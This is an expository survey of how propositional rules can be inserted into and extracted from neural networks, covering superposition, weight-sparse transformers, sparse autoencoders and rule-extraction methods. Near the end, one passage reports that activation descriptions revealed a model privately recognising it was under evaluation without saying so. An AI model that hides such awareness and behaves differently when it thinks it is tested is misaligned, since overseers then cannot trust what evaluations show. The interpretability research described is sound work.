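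The first half of the proof is short. Random directions in a large enough space are nearly at right angles, so one can choose m of them whose pairwise overlaps are all below ε/k. At most k features are active, so their combined interference with any readout stays below ε. The second half is harder because a feature's readout weights need not match the direction that stores it. Two features with overlapping directions can still be read perfectly if the readout of each is at right angles to the direction of the other. Garg and colleagues had to show that, with too few units, no choice of directions and readout weights keeps the interference below ε.

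Both formulas contain the logarithm of m, so for a fixed k the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of units. The required width grows faster with k, the number of simultaneously active features. Doubling k roughly doubles the width if any decoding is allowed, but roughly quadruples it for linear readout. Adding a constant and an activation function to the readout makes no significant difference, so the quadrupling also applies when an ordinary unit in the next layer reads the features.

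Superposition increases the number of features a network can store more than the number it can compute. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) for certain families of on-off tasks. Storing n on-off features takes on the order of log n dimensions, so the number of features that can be stored grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, a network with m units and a fixed number of layers can compute at most about m²/log m features, which is roughly quadratic growth.

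These are limits on what is possible. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) examines the compression in a model of ordinary text. The researchers first trained a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 hidden units per block, of which only the eight most active could pass on their activation. Most of these units were easy to interpret. The researchers then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 units to imitate one of the blocks. Each ordinary unit drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse units. One ordinary unit combined four unrelated patterns, including one that fired on "own" and promoted names of body parts, and another that fired on "upon" and promoted expressions of time. In the other direction, each sparse unit's activity was concentrated on about 20 ordinary units, so the mixing had a definite structure. The result supports superposition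 as a cause of mixed units, though the researchers set up the compression themselves.

Superposition makes both weights and activations hard to interpret. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on how language models work internally, measured how individual connections in a trained transformer affected its loss. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every strength, so selecting only the strongest can miss important parts of a computation and include interference.

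Two networks can store the same features and still look unrelated. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated how standard similarity measures score two networks that compress the same n features into m units along independent random directions. The expected score is roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. With 1,000 features and 100 units, it is about 0.09 on a scale where 1 means identical. Comparing the features recovered from the activations, instead of the activations themselves, largely removed the discrepancy. A key that worked for one trained network would therefore be of little use for another, even if both had learned the same propositions.

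### What training does to inserted rules

KBANN and CILP start training from a local code. Their input and output units keep their meanings, because the training examples assign a proposition to each one. The examples don't assign propositions to the hidden units for rules or to KBANN's units for intermediate conclusions, so the meanings of these units can change.

The standard formula for backpropagation shows how a rule unit can drift. After an example, the weight from input i to hidden unit j changes by

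Δwⱼᵢ = −η · δ · vⱼ · f′(sⱼ) · xᵢ.

Here η is a small step size, δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output unit's sum, vⱼ is the hidden unit's outgoing weight, f′(sⱼ) is the slope of its activation function at its current sum, and xᵢ is the input activation. In the three-rule program of the previous section, h₂ and h₃ held the two rules for r. If the network gives the wrong value for r, the update generally changes the incoming weights of both units, regardless of which rule caused the error. If the layers are fully connected, it also changes the weights from active inputs whose propositions appear in neither rule. After many such changes, h₂ may no longer stand for "p and not q".

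The factor f′(sⱼ) slows this process. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) has a slope of 0.25 at s = 0 but only about 0.007 at s = 5. CILP starts with large weights, which keep its rule units near the ends of their range, so those units should change slowly at first, which protects correct rules but also makes wrong ones harder to repair.

Bader and colleagues warned that training might erase the initial knowledge, but they gave no measurement of how far the units of either system drift. KBANN's good results don't show whether its hidden units kept their original meanings, because a network can classify better than its original rules even if those units have come to mean something else. A test would compare each rule unit's activation after training with the truth value of its original rule on new inputs. Bader and colleagues hoped for a method in which background knowledge would continue to influence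 training instead of only setting its starting point, but they considered it "entirely unclear" how to achieve this. They also warned that standard training would destroy the logical structure of some networks built for first-order programs.

### Training for readable units

Training can also include a constraint that penalises or prevents mixing. An early attempt from 2022, the softmax linear unit, changed the activation function so that fewer units would be active at once. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that it increased the share of units that respond to a single concept without making the language model worse. However, Korznikov and colleagues note that lower activity can hide a unit's other meanings without removing them.

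A stricter method forces most weights to be zero. This removes much of the freedom to mix units, because if W₁ has few nonzero entries, RW₁ usually has too many to meet the limit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used this method at OpenAI to train language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the units to be active at once.

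To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. At equal overall loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary (dense) model. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The sparse model learned one unit that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, copied the second unit's value to the end of the string. This is close to the local code of a hand-built network, in which the proposition "the string opened with a double mark" has its own unit.

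Another circuit counted how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. From this circuit, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that, outside the original task, a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. For a given total size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the models larger improved both, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a very small number for a language model. Even in the sparse models, concepts used in more complex tasks were often spread over several units that also had other functions.

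The measured gain also depends on how one finds the circuits. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found that the search could produce circuits the full model doesn't use. The search even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to answer "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Some units had one meaning in the full model and another in the extracted circuit. On a pronoun task, the full model was right 81% of the time on a type of sentence left out of the search, but many of the extracted circuits almost always got it wrong. The replication criticizes the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself works.

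Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided this problem by testing single weights without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The weight counted as interpretable only if the rule also held on new text. By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed. In a second pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training helped, but most of the nonzero weights still had no short description.

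Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active units instead of the number of connections, allowing eight active units per block in one model. To score a unit, a language model described what the unit responded to, then used only that description to predict whether the unit would be active on new examples. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. A dense model as wide as the sparse one scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than the extra units. The sparse model needed eight times as many hidden units as the dense model of equal loss. Within the range they tested, going from 64 active units to eight required only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. But the models had five layers and were trained only on simple stories, and their units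 mostly stood for concrete things such as loud noises or verbs of planning.

Some methods start from an existing network instead of training a sparse one from scratch. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses additional training to make the connections between positions in the text sparse. *DUNE* (2026) separates the meanings of mixed units by a construction that doesn't change a language model's next-word predictions. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The dense model had stored the same proposition in a mixed form, and the sparse model made it possible to find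 it.

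## Reading propositional knowledge out of a trained network

Unlike sparse training, which changes a network to make it readable, rule extraction derives explicit logical rules from the network as it is. Researchers have worked on rule extraction since the late 1980s. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini et al., 2024) compares 132 methods.

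Most methods belong to one of two families. "Decompositional" methods use each unit's weights and threshold to work out which inputs activate it, write this as a rule, and then chain the rules for all the units together. "Pedagogical" methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record its outputs and fit rules to the results.

Suppose an output unit has weights of 2, 2 and −3 from inputs a, b and c, and a threshold of 1.5. Reading the weights shows that a or b alone is enough to turn the unit on, and that when c is on, the sum is at most 1, which is below the threshold. The rules are therefore "on if a and not c" and "on if b and not c". A querying method tests all eight input combinations instead. The unit is on only for {a}, {b} and {a, b}, which gives the same two rules.

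In a network with hidden layers, a method that reads weights needs a description of every hidden unit, so a distributed code is a serious problem for it. A querying method doesn't examine the hidden units, so it can describe how outputs depend on inputs whatever code those units use. It is limited by the number of inputs, since n on-off inputs allow 2ⁿ combinations, and beyond about 30 inputs it has to work from a sample. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik developed in the mid-1990s, used the network to label artificial examples and fitted a decision tree to the labels.

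### What extracted rules have to get right

The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares answers with the truth, so rules with perfect fidelity make the same mistakes as the network.

Soundness and completeness concern all possible inputs. Rules are sound if they never derive a conclusion that the network would not give, and complete if they derive every conclusion that it would. For example, take a network that answers "yes" when at least two of a, b and c are on, and count all eight inputs equally:

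| Extracted rules for "yes" | Inputs with a different answer | Fidelity | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | {a, c}, {b, c} | 6/8 | yes | no |
| a | {a}, {b, c} | 6/8 | no | no |
| a; b; c | {a}, {b}, {c} | 5/8 | no | yes |
| none | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c}, {a, b, c} | 4/8 | yes | no |
| a and b; a and c; b and c | none | 8/8 | yes | yes |

The first two rule sets have the same fidelity, but only the first is safe to reason with. The second could reach 100% fidelity on real data if, in that data, a never occurs alone and b and c never occur without a. It would then fail only on cases that nobody had tested. A method that extracts no rules is trivially sound.

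Readability is harder to define, and most work measures the number and length of the rules instead. A rule set can be too large to follow even in a notation that is easy to read in small sets. Ciatto and colleagues make this point about decision trees, which people usually consider interpretable but become harder to follow as the problem grows.

### Why short rules need counting

A single unit can be unreadable even when all its weights are known. For example, a unit with 20 inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 9.5 switches on when at least 10 inputs are on. The 20 weights and the threshold describe the unit completely.

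Now try to write it with ordinary rules, whose conditions are joined by "and". Take any input with exactly ten atoms true. A sound rule that applies to it must require all ten. If the rule left one out, we could switch that atom off, and the rule would still apply with only nine true. Every such input therefore needs a rule of its own, and there are

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

of them. Allowing "not" in the rules doesn't help, because switching an atom off can't violate a "not" condition. For a unit that needs 15 of 30 inputs, the number is over 155 million.

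In a notation that allows counting, the unit needs only one M-of-N rule, "on if at least 10 of these 20 inputs are on". "And" and "or" are special cases of this kind of rule, N-of-N and 1-of-N. The choice of notation changes the number of rules but not the complexity of the unit, so a very large rule set doesn't prove that a network has learned something complex.

Towell and Shavlik used such rules to get knowledge back out of KBANN, in their 1993 paper *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. For each hidden and output unit, their method works as follows:

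1. Group incoming weights of similar size.
2. Replace each weight by the average of its group.
3. Drop any group that can't affect whether the unit switches on.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
5. Write what is left as a rule, and simplify it into M-of-N form where possible.

Suppose a trained unit has a threshold of 8, weights of 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0 from inputs a, b and c, and weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 from d, e and f. Averaging within each group gives weights of 5 and 0.5. Any two of the large weights then add up to 10, which exceeds the threshold, but one large weight and all three small ones add up to only 6.5. The small group therefore never affects the output, and the rule is "on if at least 2 of {a, b, c}". This rule is also exact for the original weights, but in general averaging can change some outputs, so the thresholds need retraining.

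The method suits KBANN because the conditions of an inserted rule start with equal weights, so groups of similar weights are likely to remain after training. It assumes that units are almost fully on or off, since the rules cannot represent an activation of 0.5. It also assumes that the hidden units still mean roughly what the original rules said, because the extracted rules reuse their names. Towell and Shavlik tested the method on problems of recognising genes in DNA and reported that the rules came close to the accuracy of the networks and did better than rules from methods that revise symbolic rules directly. This is reasonable evidence that the names kept some meaning, but it is indirect, because accurate rules can have misleading labels.

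### What it costs to guarantee soundness

A grouping method gives no general guarantee. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Trained Neural Networks*, d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) sought one by ordering the sets of inputs. Suppose that switching on any input can only push the output towards "on". If {a, b} switches the output on, so does every larger set that contains a and b, and if {a, b} leaves it off, so does every subset. None of those other sets needs testing. An input that always pushes towards "off" can be replaced by its negation. For networks in which every input pushes in one direction only, which they call regular, they proved that this kind of search is sound and complete.

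Trained networks are often not regular. Even the hand-built network for the rules "r if p and not q" and "r if q and not p" is irregular, since p raises r through one hidden unit and lowers it through the other. But each single unit is regular, because each input reaches it through one weight, which has only one sign. So for the general case, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues extract rules from small parts of the network and combine them.

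Combining the parts preserves soundness but not completeness. Suppose a hidden unit counts as true when its activation is above 0.6, and the output needs a total of 1.5 from two such units with weight 1. If both units are always at 0.9 when they are true, the output switches on whenever both are true. But a sound method must allow for the worst case, where the total is barely above 1.2, so it has to leave out the rule "on if h₁ and h₂". In experiments that included DNA problems, the extracted rules still had very high fidelity.

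Harder and Besold (2018), in *Learning Łukasiewicz Logic*, avoided irregular networks by restricting training. They started from a version of the 1994 construction for a logic with a third truth value, "unknown". Each atom has two units, one for "true" and one for "false", and is unknown if neither is active. A condition "not B" can then use the "false" unit of B, so the network needs no negative weights. Ordinary training could introduce negative weights, so they had each unit use half the square of each stored weight. As a result, more activity can never switch a unit off, even after training, and a run with feedback always settles.

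Their extraction method uses two searches. One starts with every input off and adds inputs one at a time, while the other starts with every input on and removes them. When the first search finds a set that activates the output, it records the set as the body of a rule and skips every larger set that contains it. When the second finds a set that doesn't activate the output, it records that set and skips its subsets. Together they are guaranteed to find all the smallest sets that activate an output and all the largest that don't, but only if the network is run in a way that ensures adding an input never removes a conclusion. This excludes the interpretation closest to the logic they started from, in which new information can overturn an earlier inference.

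Using the order reduces the number of tests, but many remain. For the unit that needs 10 of 20 inputs, a method that can only query the unit has to test every set of exactly ten inputs and every set of exactly nine. Changing the unit's output on any one of these sets would produce a function that still respects the order, so no other test could reveal the change. That makes 184,756 + 167,960 = 352,716 tests, about a third of all possible input combinations. Harder and Besold considered their method viable "at least for small sample sizes" and remarked that extraction from networks tends to be intractable.

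### Deep networks and conditions without names

Deep networks add a problem that neither counting nor ordering solves. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), Odense and d'Avila Garcez looked for M-of-N rules that describe each layer of an image network in terms of the layer before, and measured how much accuracy was lost as the rules got shorter. Rules with as few as 3 of 128 units often matched the final layer more than 99% of the time. For units in the internal layers, they often found no rule that was both short and accurate, and they suggested that extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining what happens inside a network.

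Even the good rules can be hard to interpret. A typical one would be "the image shows a 7 if at least 2 of h₁₂, h₄₀ and h₉₇ are on". In KBANN, the hidden units inherited names from an expert's rules. A network that starts from random weights has no such names, so the reader learns almost nothing from this rule, even though it is precise. It also isn't fully symbolic by Ciatto and colleagues' standard, which requires each symbol to have a meaning, because a single number in a distributed code has almost no meaning without the numbers around it.

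One could remove the unnamed conditions by replacing each hidden unit with its own rule until only inputs are left, but the rule set would become very long. Suppose every unit switches on when at least two of its three inputs do, and no two units share an input. One unit needs three "and" rules, one for each pair of inputs. In a two-layer network, there are three pairs of lower units that can switch on the top unit, and each unit in a pair has three rules of its own, which gives 3 × 3² = 27 rules. A third layer gives 3 × 27² = 2,187, and a fourth gives 3 × 2,187², or about 14 million. The four-layer network has only 40 units and 81 inputs. Forty M-of-N rules describe it completely, but 13 of them have only hidden units as conditions.

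The rules are therefore either short but about unnamed things, or about named conditions but too long to read. Long rules are even less attractive for an image network, because their named conditions would be about single pixels. One solution would be to find conditions inside the network that have a recognisable meaning and are few enough to keep the rules short.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of conditions

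A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find such conditions. This second, smaller network rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called its dictionary. Researchers hope that, if the layer stores features in superposition, each direction in the dictionary will match one feature, even though no unit does.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, writes out the basic design. Let y be the activations of the layer. An encoder computes a list of amounts

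c = ReLU(Wy + b),

where ReLU is the rectifier and W and b are learned. A decoder multiplies each amount by a direction of length 1 and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction Ψc. Training minimises the average of

½‖y − Ψc‖² + λ‖c‖₁.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. In the second, ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the amounts, so the term penalizes using many entries at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, a person or a language model can label an entry based on the inputs that activate it most strongly.

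The second term matters in the earlier example, where three directions stored three features in two units. With features 1 and 2 active, the activations were (0.5, 0.87). The amounts (1, 1, 0) reproduce these activations exactly, but so do (2, 2, 1), because adding the same amount of all three directions leaves the activations unchanged. The correct amounts, (1, 1, 0), sum to 2 and the others sum to 5, so the penalty selects the correct ones.

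But the penalty can also select the wrong dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has room for another direction, (0.5, 0.87). One entry with amount 1 then replaces two, which halves the penalty. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, the penalty therefore favors learning an entry for the combination. Plascencia describes a known failure of this kind, in which a specific feature never occurs without a broader one, as "dog" never occurs without "animal". The dictionary may then contain "dog" and "animal except dog". The rule "barks if dog" would still hold, but "breathes if animal" would be wrong for dogs.

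Sparse autoencoders find directions that people recognise. The best-known entry in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, and increasing its activation made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active at a time on average. The bridge entry stands for a concept rather than a proposition that can be true or false, but it is much closer to a usable condition than h₁₂ is.

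The reconstruction leaves a good deal out. For Claude 3 Sonnet, it accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that even with the best autoencoders of the time, replacing a single layer's activations with their reconstruction usually left the language model predicting text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. In the terms of rule extraction, the dictionary itself had low fidelity, even before it was used to write rules.

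### Whether the dictionary is the right one

A good reconstruction would not show that a dictionary has found the true features either. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the freedom that lets training mix hidden units also affects attempts to undo the mixing. If the activations are y = Az, where z lists the true features and the columns of A are their directions, then for any invertible matrix M the dictionary AM, with the features M⁻¹z, produces the same activations. Without a further assumption, we can't tell from the activations which dictionary is the true one.

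A sparsity assumption can help. If at most k features are active at once, two different feature lists differ in at most 2k places. A known dictionary therefore gives a unique answer if no nonzero list with at most 2k nonzero entries produces zero activations. The three directions in the plane meet this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. If amounts can be negative, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both give (0.5, 0.87). There are also proofs that an unknown dictionary can be learned from data that are sparse and varied enough, but they don't show that a particular training method will succeed.

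In practice, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary changes with its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. When they compared dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries in one had a counterpart in the other. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be taken for the list of features the model uses.

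An autoencoder can reconstruct its data almost perfectly and still learn a dictionary that is almost entirely wrong. Plascencia showed this on artificial data, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. The data had 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with about eight or fewer features active at a time. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of 200 autoencoders recovered the whole dictionary. In the best of the ten settings, an average of only 3.6% of the true features had an entry of their own that pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.95, where 1 means identical). The share of active entries was also 10 to 28 times as large in the learned codes as in the true ones. Training for twice as long made no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it, and a further 3,300 runs with the usual training procedure didn't change the result either.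 The study covers only the basic design, and doubling the size of the dictionary improved the match, so newer designs may do better.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues asked what happens when known features occur in new combinations. This matters for logic, where a rule about p has to work whatever else is true. Their simplest example has three features, and the training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The task is to say whether feature 1 is above 0.5. Since feature 1 always comes with feature 2 in training, a method can do well there by tracking the wrong feature, and testing on features 1 and 3 together exposes this.

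The experiments used between 50 and 10,000 artificial features, always more than the number of dimensions. The benchmark was FISTA, an iterative method that was given the true dictionary and searched for the best sparse code anew for every input, whereas an autoencoder's encoder computes its code in a single pass. FISTA was correct about 97% of the time on the new combinations at every size, so the information was still in the activations. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations.

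To test whether the autoencoder failed because of its quick encoder or its dictionary, the researchers kept the learned dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA. Recovery hardly improved, so the dictionary was the main problem. An older approach, which alternates between finding codes with FISTA and adjusting the dictionary, did better with up to 500 features, where it reached 92% on new combinations against 83% for the linear probe. With 100 features and 47 dimensions, it needed about 1,000 examples to recover the features almost perfectly, and more data did not bring the autoencoders up to its level. But it failed on large dictionaries. With 5,000 features, its directions had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

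The width formulas of Garg and colleagues suggest that reading every feature with a linear probe, instead of using dictionaries, could fail. Barin-Pacela and colleagues applied these formulas to a million features with 100 active at once and found that a linear method needs about 20,000 dimensions, while a nonlinear one needs about 920. A typical layer with 4,096 dimensions would be wide enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one. These figures are only a rough guide because they leave out the formulas' unknown constants.

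The differences were small on a real language model. When the researchers classified texts from eight datasets using activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, the older approach averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the sparse autoencoder 94.6%. These tests did not deliberately include new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark of ordinary text holds out known combinations. The failure on new combinations is therefore well supported for artificial data, but it remains an open question for language models.

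### Other ways to get names

Some researchers now doubt that a second dictionary is necessary. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that the classic evidence for superposition in image networks came mostly from faults in their architecture and from weak tools. InceptionV1, an early image network, had almost no interpretable units in its last layer. Changing the architecture, while keeping the same size and training data, made 99 to 100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis.

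*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related evidence from Goodfire on language models. In models that use only some of their units on each input, removing the weakest 92% of unit activations raised the loss by just 2.9%. The post adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for their unpublished architectures. If it does, people who read a network's weights could have named conditions to work with after all. This fits the finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits of hidden units can be small, but it is hard to reconcile with the mixed units that Korznikov and colleagues produced by compression. Large models may simply be less compressed.

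Another approach drops the fixed list and translates activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output. The descriptions are readable from the start, but training rewards only the reconstruction, so it doesn't directly require them to be faithful. A description also isn't a rule, because it covers one activation and doesn't specify what follows from it.

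Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have meanwhile moved away from trying to decompose networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, and now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

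Lindsey gives practical reasons, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour by deployed models and the worry that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey also writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is going better. This means that the people with the best access to large models no longer treat a complete symbolic reading as their main goal. It does not show that full decomposition is impossible, and sparse autoencoders remain in use. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them a valuable tool.

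### Whether there is a separate state to find

Extraction from hidden units assumes that each condition refers to something in the network. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) gave a well-known philosophical argument that this is false for at least some networks. They argued that people's ordinary explanations of behaviour by beliefs assume "propositional modularity": beliefs are separate states, each has a content, and each can cause something by itself.

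In one of their examples, Inspector Clouseau believes that a hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. A butler says he spent the night at the hotel and took the morning train home. Clouseau could conclude from either belief alone that the butler is lying. Common sense allows that he used only one of them, and that there is a fact about which one.

To show how a network might lack such states, Ramsey and colleagues trained one to judge 16 simple propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units (coding the subject and predicate), four hidden units and one output unit. The network uses the same four hidden units and largely the same weights for all 16 judgements. They argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition contributed to a given answer from this network, because all of them contribute to every answer.

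They then trained a second network on the same 16 propositions plus one more, "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, not just in some part that could hold the new proposition. Both networks represent that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing common to their units and weights that could count as that belief. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, beliefs as common sense conceives them don't exist. In a later reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich described the claim as an incompatibility between common sense and "certain sorts of connectionist models" of belief.

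The argument doesn't affect extraction by querying. Sixteen on-off inputs have only 65,536 possible combinations, so one could try them all and write down a sound and complete set of rules for either network. Those rules would describe the network's outputs, whereas Ramsey and colleagues were asking about the states that produce those outputs. The argument is a more serious challenge to methods that read the weights.

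Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, objected that even if the same units and connections encode several representations, it doesn't follow that all of these are causally active whenever one is. They offered a network as a counterexample. A much simpler example is a threshold unit with weights of 1 from p and q and a threshold of 0.5, which stores both "r if p" and "r if q". When only p is on, the connection from q carries no signal, and we could change its weight to any value without affecting the output, so only "r if p" is causally active.

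In the simple case, each rule has its own connection. The part that acts separately is the part that isn't shared, so a defender of the 1990 argument can say that the example is not distributed in the relevant sense. A convincing counterexample needs shared weights that still make separate contributions.

The comparison between the two networks seems weaker than the point about shared weights. Networks trained from different starting points usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same things, so different weights are poor evidence that two networks have no state in common. One might have to recover the features of the two 1990 networks to see what they share, as with the networks that Liu and colleagues compared.

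The conclusion about beliefs also doesn't follow directly from the networks. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, pointed out that a theory can fail to support common sense without refuting it. Quantum physics doesn't include tables among its basic objects, but nobody concludes that there are no tables. Someone who is sure that people have separate beliefs can also take the argument as evidence that human memory doesn't work like these networks.

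Evidence from more recent networks is mixed. Training produced a quotation-mark unit in Gao and colleagues' sparse language model, and this unit is a separate state with its own content and effect. But it holds a fact about the current string, which disappears with the next input. Ramsey and colleagues were concerned with lasting knowledge, such as the fact that dogs have fur, which a network stores in its weights. A dictionary of activation patterns can show that such a fact has become active without showing whether or where the network stores it separately.

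## Why infinitely many atoms rule out one unit per atom

The complaint that neural networks could not get beyond propositions predates the 2004 paper. In his commentary *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987, printed 1988), the AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote that the networks of the time suffered from the "unary or even propositional fixation of 1950s pattern recognition". A unary predicate takes a single argument. One of his examples was a network that recognised types of room only from features of the room itself, such as whether it contains a stove. Such features cannot express what a butler's pantry is, because it is defined by its position between the kitchen and the dining room. McCarthy thought that handling this might require an entirely different network.

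A network with one unit for every ground atom of the form between(x, y, z) needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 units for a house with 10 rooms. If the owner adds an eleventh room, the network needs 331 more, and whatever it has learned about the old atoms doesn't automatically carry over to the new ones. It therefore lacks what McCarthy called elaboration tolerance, the ability of a representation to take additional phenomena into account. In his later *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*, McCarthy (1988) still found that connectionism didn't deal with this problem. Bader and colleagues repeated his criticism in their chapter on the Core Method and judged that, on closer analysis, several later systems for parts of first-order logic were still propositional.

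For the house, giving every atom its own unit is possible, but it takes many units and is inflexible. Once the language has a function symbol, there are infinitely many atoms, so a finite network can't have a unit for each.

### The argument in steps

The half-sentence of 2004 leaves most of the argument unstated. Written out, it has three premises:

1. The network has a finite number of units, n.
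2. The activations of these units at one moment must be able to represent any interpretation, which means the truth value of every ground atom.
3. The Herbrand base contains infinitely many ground atoms.

Some atoms therefore have no unit of their own. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) presents an earlier version of the framework for encoding knowledge bases and states this result more formally. If a code ties each atom to its own visible unit, a knowledge base that mentions m atoms needs at least m units, so no network can encode a knowledge base whose models contain an unbounded number of atoms.

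The premises also support a stronger conclusion, that at least one unit must help carry infinitely many atoms. A unit *helps carry* an atom if the truth value we decode for the atom can depend on the unit's activation. Every atom needs at least one such unit, because the atom is true in some interpretations and false in others. The units that help carry an atom form a group, and n units can form only 2ⁿ − 1 different non-empty groups (seven for three units). Since there are infinitely many atoms, infinitely many of them must share the same group, and every unit in that group helps carry all of them.

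In a network with finitely many units, all but finitely many atoms of an infinite base depend on at least one unit that carries infinitely many atoms, because the other units together carry only finitely many. To read such an atom, one has to know both which units carry it and how their activations encode it. A few atoms can still have their own units. For example, one unit could carry only even(0) while a second carries all the other atoms.

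### How many atoms fit into a finite number of states

So far, nothing limits how much a single activation can hold. Suppose that each unit stores k bits, so it can take at most 2ᵏ values. Then n units have at most 2ⁿᵏ states. There are 2ᵐ ways to assign truth values to m atoms, so a network can distinguish all of these assignments only if m ≤ nk, whether its code is local or distributed. A layer of 4,096 units with 16 bits each can therefore distinguish every assignment to at most 65,536 atoms, which is enough to cover *even* and *odd* for each number from 0 to 32,767.

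To represent every interpretation exactly, a finite network therefore needs at least one unit with unlimited precision, such as one whose activation can be any real number. Otherwise it has to approximate, for instance by representing the first m atoms correctly and ignoring the rest.

Approximation creates a difficulty for the original claim, because a finite list of atoms can have a unit each again. Bader and colleagues give the part of the even/odd program that concerns its first three atoms:

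```
even(0).
even(s(0)) if odd(0).
odd(0)     if not even(0).
```

These rules contain no variables, so the 1994 construction can turn them into a network with a local code. The same method works for any larger finite part. The numbers from 0 to 1,000 give 2,002 atoms with one rule each, so the network needs 6,006 units. Every atom after the first depends only on the one before it, so the network settles after at most 2,002 passes. According to Bader and Hitzler, Seda and Lane used this method and showed that finite parts of the ground program can approximate certain programs, including all those without negation, as accurately as one likes.

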